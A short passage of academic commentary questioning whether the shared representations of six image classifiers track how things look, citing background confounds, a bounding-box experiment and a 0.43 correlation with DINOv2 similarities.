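The argument also doesn't show that the networks' common structure is a better account of how things look. All six learned from the same photographs, so they could all rely on backgrounds in the same way, and Huang and colleagues' bounding-box experiment only partly rules this out. Bersch and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.43 between classifiers' templates and DINOv2's picture similarities, which suggests that networks trained in different ways may have less in common.
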